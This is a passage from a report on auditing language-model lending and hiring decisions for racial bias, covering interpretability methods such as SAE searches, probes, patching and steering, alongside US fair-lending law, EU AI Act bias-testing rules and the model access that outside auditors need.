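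Where in the text the SAEs were run may matter more. If Tripathy and Buckmann ran them only at the last token, as in their other measurements, they could have missed a feature that activates only where a name appears. Ahsan and Wallace avoided this problem by taking each feature's highest value over the whole note.

The result also depends on how the features are labelled. The search did find features that differed between the two sets of names, but they counted as unrelated to race because of what they seemed to represent. A feature that seems to be about highways can also respond to blood vessels in a hospital note, and the features that reduced racial stereotypes in Shan and Mueller's experiment seemed to be about dates and code. A feature labelled "legal terms" might respond differently to the two sets of names in a mortgage application and affect the decision.

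A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that no feature with a recognisably racial label ranked highly in one dictionary, at the layers and positions the auditor examined. That is not enough to clear the model. Tripathy and Buckmann themselves warn that relying on such searches could create a false sense of security.

An auditor can test how sensitive a search is by using a signal known to be present. They could state the applicant's race in the mortgage applications, run the same search, and then repeat it with weaker cues, such as membership in a Black professional association. If the search misses stated race, the auditor can't conclude anything from its finding nothing when names are the only cue. The auditor could also remove the highest-ranked features, whatever their labels, and count how many decisions change for each group, then compare those counts with the results of removing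 random features that are equally active.

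## What internal evidence can settle for lenders, employers and regulators

Courts and regulators ask whether a loan model treated someone differently because of race, whether a neutral rule hurts one group more than another, whether the lender could have used a less discriminatory model, and whether the lender's reasons for a refusal are accurate. They rarely need to know whether the model encodes race. Auditors can answer much of what the law asks by comparing the model's outputs. Activations help most when auditors can't change a person's group in the input without changing other details, or can't tell what caused a difference in outcomes between groups.

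### Treating an applicant differently because of race

US lenders may not base a decision on race, sex or another protected attribute. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes this ban on "disparate treatment" as one of two main doctrines in fair-lending law. Title VII is the main federal law against discrimination by employers.

The most direct test is to rerun the applicant's file under other names, which doesn't require reading the model's activations. Suppose the model denies Lakisha's application, approves it under several White-associated names, and denies it again under other Black-associated names. That is good evidence that the name's racial association changed the decision.

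A probe adds little evidence about whether a model treats groups differently. Lenders already screen conventional models for input variables that correlate closely with a protected attribute. If they applied the same screen to activations, they would reject almost any language model that reads names, including one that gives the same answer when only the name in a file changes.

Intervening on the model's activations is more useful when the auditor can't swap a cue in the text without changing something else that matters. A college or a previous employer may suggest an applicant's race, but changing it also changes the applicant's qualifications. The auditor could instead swap only the racial component of the activations, as in the test proposed earlier for the Howard and Georgetown CVs. A reversed decision would support a claim of different treatment if the result held up under the controls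 described there. Steering with forty times the natural difference would show only that the model could discriminate.

Casper and colleagues argue that internal evidence can also help show that a model treats groups equally. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of test conversations. This reasoning holds for the last activation before the answer, because the answer depends on nothing else. But one classifier's failure isn't enough, because a more flexible classifier may still succeed, as one did on Kim and colleagues' edited X-ray features.

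### Neutral rules with unequal effects

The second doctrine, disparate impact, concerns rules that don't mention race but disadvantage one group without a sufficient business reason. Matched pairs can't detect this. A model that penalises short credit histories gives Emily and Lakisha the same answer on the same file, but may deny more Black applicants if more of them have short histories.

The auditor therefore has to compare decisions about real applicants. Lenders commonly use the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of one group divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 36% of Black applicants and 45% of White ones, the ratio is 0.8. No internal method can replace this comparison, because the ratio depends on who applies as well as on the model.

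Internal methods might help find the rule responsible for a difference in how a model treats groups. A conventional credit model has a list of input variables to check, but a language model can respond to anything in a file. A search through its internal features might reveal an unexpected rule, which the auditor could confirm by editing the files.

Whether US credit law still forbids disparate impact is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing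 disparate-impact claims too.

The agencies' interpretation of the Act is not final. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact, and borrowers can still sue. They say the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers it too. On 29 October, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced a suit against the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

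States can act as well. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*), so a lender that stops testing for unequal effects is still taking a legal risk.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

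When a lender finds a disparity, it may look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most of the practitioners Black and colleagues interviewed used drop-one analysis, which means removing each input variable in turn and retraining the model without it. A few described searching thousands of candidate models for the fairest one whose performance was within 1 or 2% of the best.

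A language model that reads a whole file has no fixed list of variables to drop, and retraining it thousands of times would be very expensive. Editing its activations is a cheaper way to produce candidate models, but the lender would still have to judge each one by its decisions. Removing race from the X-ray models, for example, hardly reduced the gap between racial groups, so it didn't produce a less discriminatory alternative.

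Such edits also raise a legal problem, because finding a race direction requires examples labelled by race. Many lenders believe that using protected attributes while building a model could count as disparate treatment, even if the aim is to reduce a gap. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading but found that it discourages firms from using newer methods. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from invented prompts, not customer records, but a cautious lawyer might still object because the edit uses race to change decisions.

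### Checking the reasons for a refusal

The CFPB did not mention the part of Regulation B on notices to rejected applicants in its summary of its April changes. Comparing outputs with inputs can expose some false reasons, as with the mortgage models whose outputs cited a credit history that was missing from the file. A reason can also be true of the applicant but have little to do with the decision.

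In an invented example, a model denies Lakisha's application and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. An auditor can test whether that was the real reason by changing one item in the application at a time and measuring the decision margin after each change.

| Change to the file | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | −0.4 |
| Income raised to the average for approved applicants | −0.3 |
| Loan reduced to the average share of the property's value | +0.9 |
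| Name changed to Emily | −0.1 |

A higher income would not have led to approval, but a smaller loan would have, so the stated reason would mislead her about what to change. Changing the name didn't reverse the decision either, but it moved the margin three times as far as changing the income did. The auditor should therefore test the name on applications closer to the approval threshold.

Changing one item at a time in a loan application can miss combinations, such as an income that matters only when the loan is small. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on inputs and outputs often misidentify causes. Patching the activations at the income figure could show how much the decision depends on it, while a probe could show only that the figure is encoded in the model's activations. Lenders would risk giving applicants the wrong reasons if they relied on feature labels, which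 can be wrong for specialised text.

### How lenders test their models

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test for discrimination. Everyone they spoke to at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. These units usually rank models by risk, review the input variables, measure disparities in the riskiest models, and look for alternatives if they find a disparity. No participant described a method that involved reading a model's activations. One engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks to reduce bias and found this much more effective than drop-one analysis.

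Practice varied greatly beyond those basic steps. Some firms rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One participant recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let models get 2.5 or 5% worse over time before retraining them. Executives could overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk.

Many firms keep the people who build models away from demographic data, and sometimes from the results of bias tests. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, so that they couldn't use it to infer applicants' demographics. These barriers would make an audit of a model's internals awkward, because someone has to combine group labels with detailed knowledge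 of the model.

Outside mortgage lending, firms generally lack applicants' own statements of their race, so they often estimate race labels from surnames and addresses.

Regulatory supervision was the strongest motive for this work. Financial regulators can routinely send examiners to a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the agency that enforces Title VII relies almost entirely on complaints. Participants worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Supervision also influenced what firms left out of their tests. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

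The study left out smaller lenders and state regulators, and participants may have described their employers too favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB's new rule. If examinations mattered as much as the participants said, lenders will probably test less for disparate impact now that federal examiners have stopped looking for it, even though borrowers can still sue.

### European rules on bias testing and sensitive data

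The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

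To test a system on real applicants, a provider may need to know their ethnicity or health, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. Age and gender are not in that category. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access, record their reasons, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

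Article 4a gives the same permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, but does not require them to test for bias. Data protection authorities had asked that the permission stay narrow, according to the National Law Review. The AI Act otherwise leaves EU data protection law intact, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

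The preference for synthetic data suits patching and steering, since researchers usually do both with invented matched pairs. But invented applicants can't show how often real ones are approved. Article 4a also bars "other parties" from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, without defining the phrase, so it is unclear whether an auditor hired by the provider is excluded. A cautious provider might keep the labels, run the auditor's code itself, and return only summary figures such as a probe's accuracy. The auditor would then need a way to check that the provider had used the right labels and the right model.

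### What an outside auditor needs

The data an auditor needs depends on the test, as does the access to the model.

| Test | Access to the model | Applicant files | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Queries | Invented or real | Not needed, because the auditor sets the cue |
| Approval rates | Past decisions or queries | Real | Needed |
| Probe | Activations | Invented or real | Needed, but the auditor can assign them to invented files |
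| Patching, steering or ablation | Ability to change activations | Usually matched pairs | Needed to find a group's direction |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | Ability to edit or retrain | Real, ideally with repayment records | Needed |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem, and outputs do little to help the auditor find the cause. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For a loan model, the training data could show whether the model learned from past decisions in which race predicted denial.

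Much of their evidence comes from attacks that search for inputs on which a model fails, where access to the weights helps a great deal. The case for such access is less clear in audits of group treatment. In a test on mortgage decisions, varying the neighbourhood description revealed more than steering did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors can use the same queries on any kind of model, with fewer of the risks that come with deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

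Those risks include the loss of trade secrets and model theft. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. They also acknowledge that some internal data could help an outsider reconstruct a model's weights, even if the developer never shares them.

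To protect a developer's model and data, an auditor could develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run them on the real ones. Auditors who need full access could work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which already protect companies during financial audits, could apply here too.

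These measures protect the developer more than the applicants. Activations from a real loan file can reveal the applicant's race or health even if the lender never shares the file. Removing names from the records would not solve this, because a probe might recover the same information from what remains. Using invented files avoids the problem when they are adequate for the test.

EU law gives some parties a way to obtain access to a model. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what technical access the provider will get. If a lender turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must offer access for testing, unless it has clearly prohibited that use. For systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access and can appoint outside auditors. National equality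 bodies can request documentation, which is useful but not enough to run a probe.

### From open models to systems in use

None of the internal experiments in the earlier sections tested a system that a lender, employer or hospital was using to make decisions. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet came closest because it examined a commercial model, but it used benchmark questions. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that outside audits of leading proprietary systems had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on querying them. Fair-lending examinations are confidential, so a lender could have audited a model's internal computations without outsiders hearing about it.

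Researchers' results are directly relevant to a lender that runs the same open model they tested, with the same prompt and similar applications. Each change to the model or prompt makes those results less reliable, as Chandna and colleagues' experiment with Shakespeare suggests.

Results from one model don't reliably predict results from another. Steering worked differently in each of the three mortgage models, and even the direction of hiring gaps varied between models. Most of the open models tested had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and there is no simple rule for extending the results to much larger models. A lender can reuse the test designs and controls, but it has to measure the effects on its own model.

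The language model may also be only part of the system. A bank might combine its answer with a credit score, apply a fixed approval threshold, and send borderline cases to an underwriter. These steps could remove a gap in the model's margins or create one that the model doesn't have, so the auditor also has to compare the bank's final decisions across groups.
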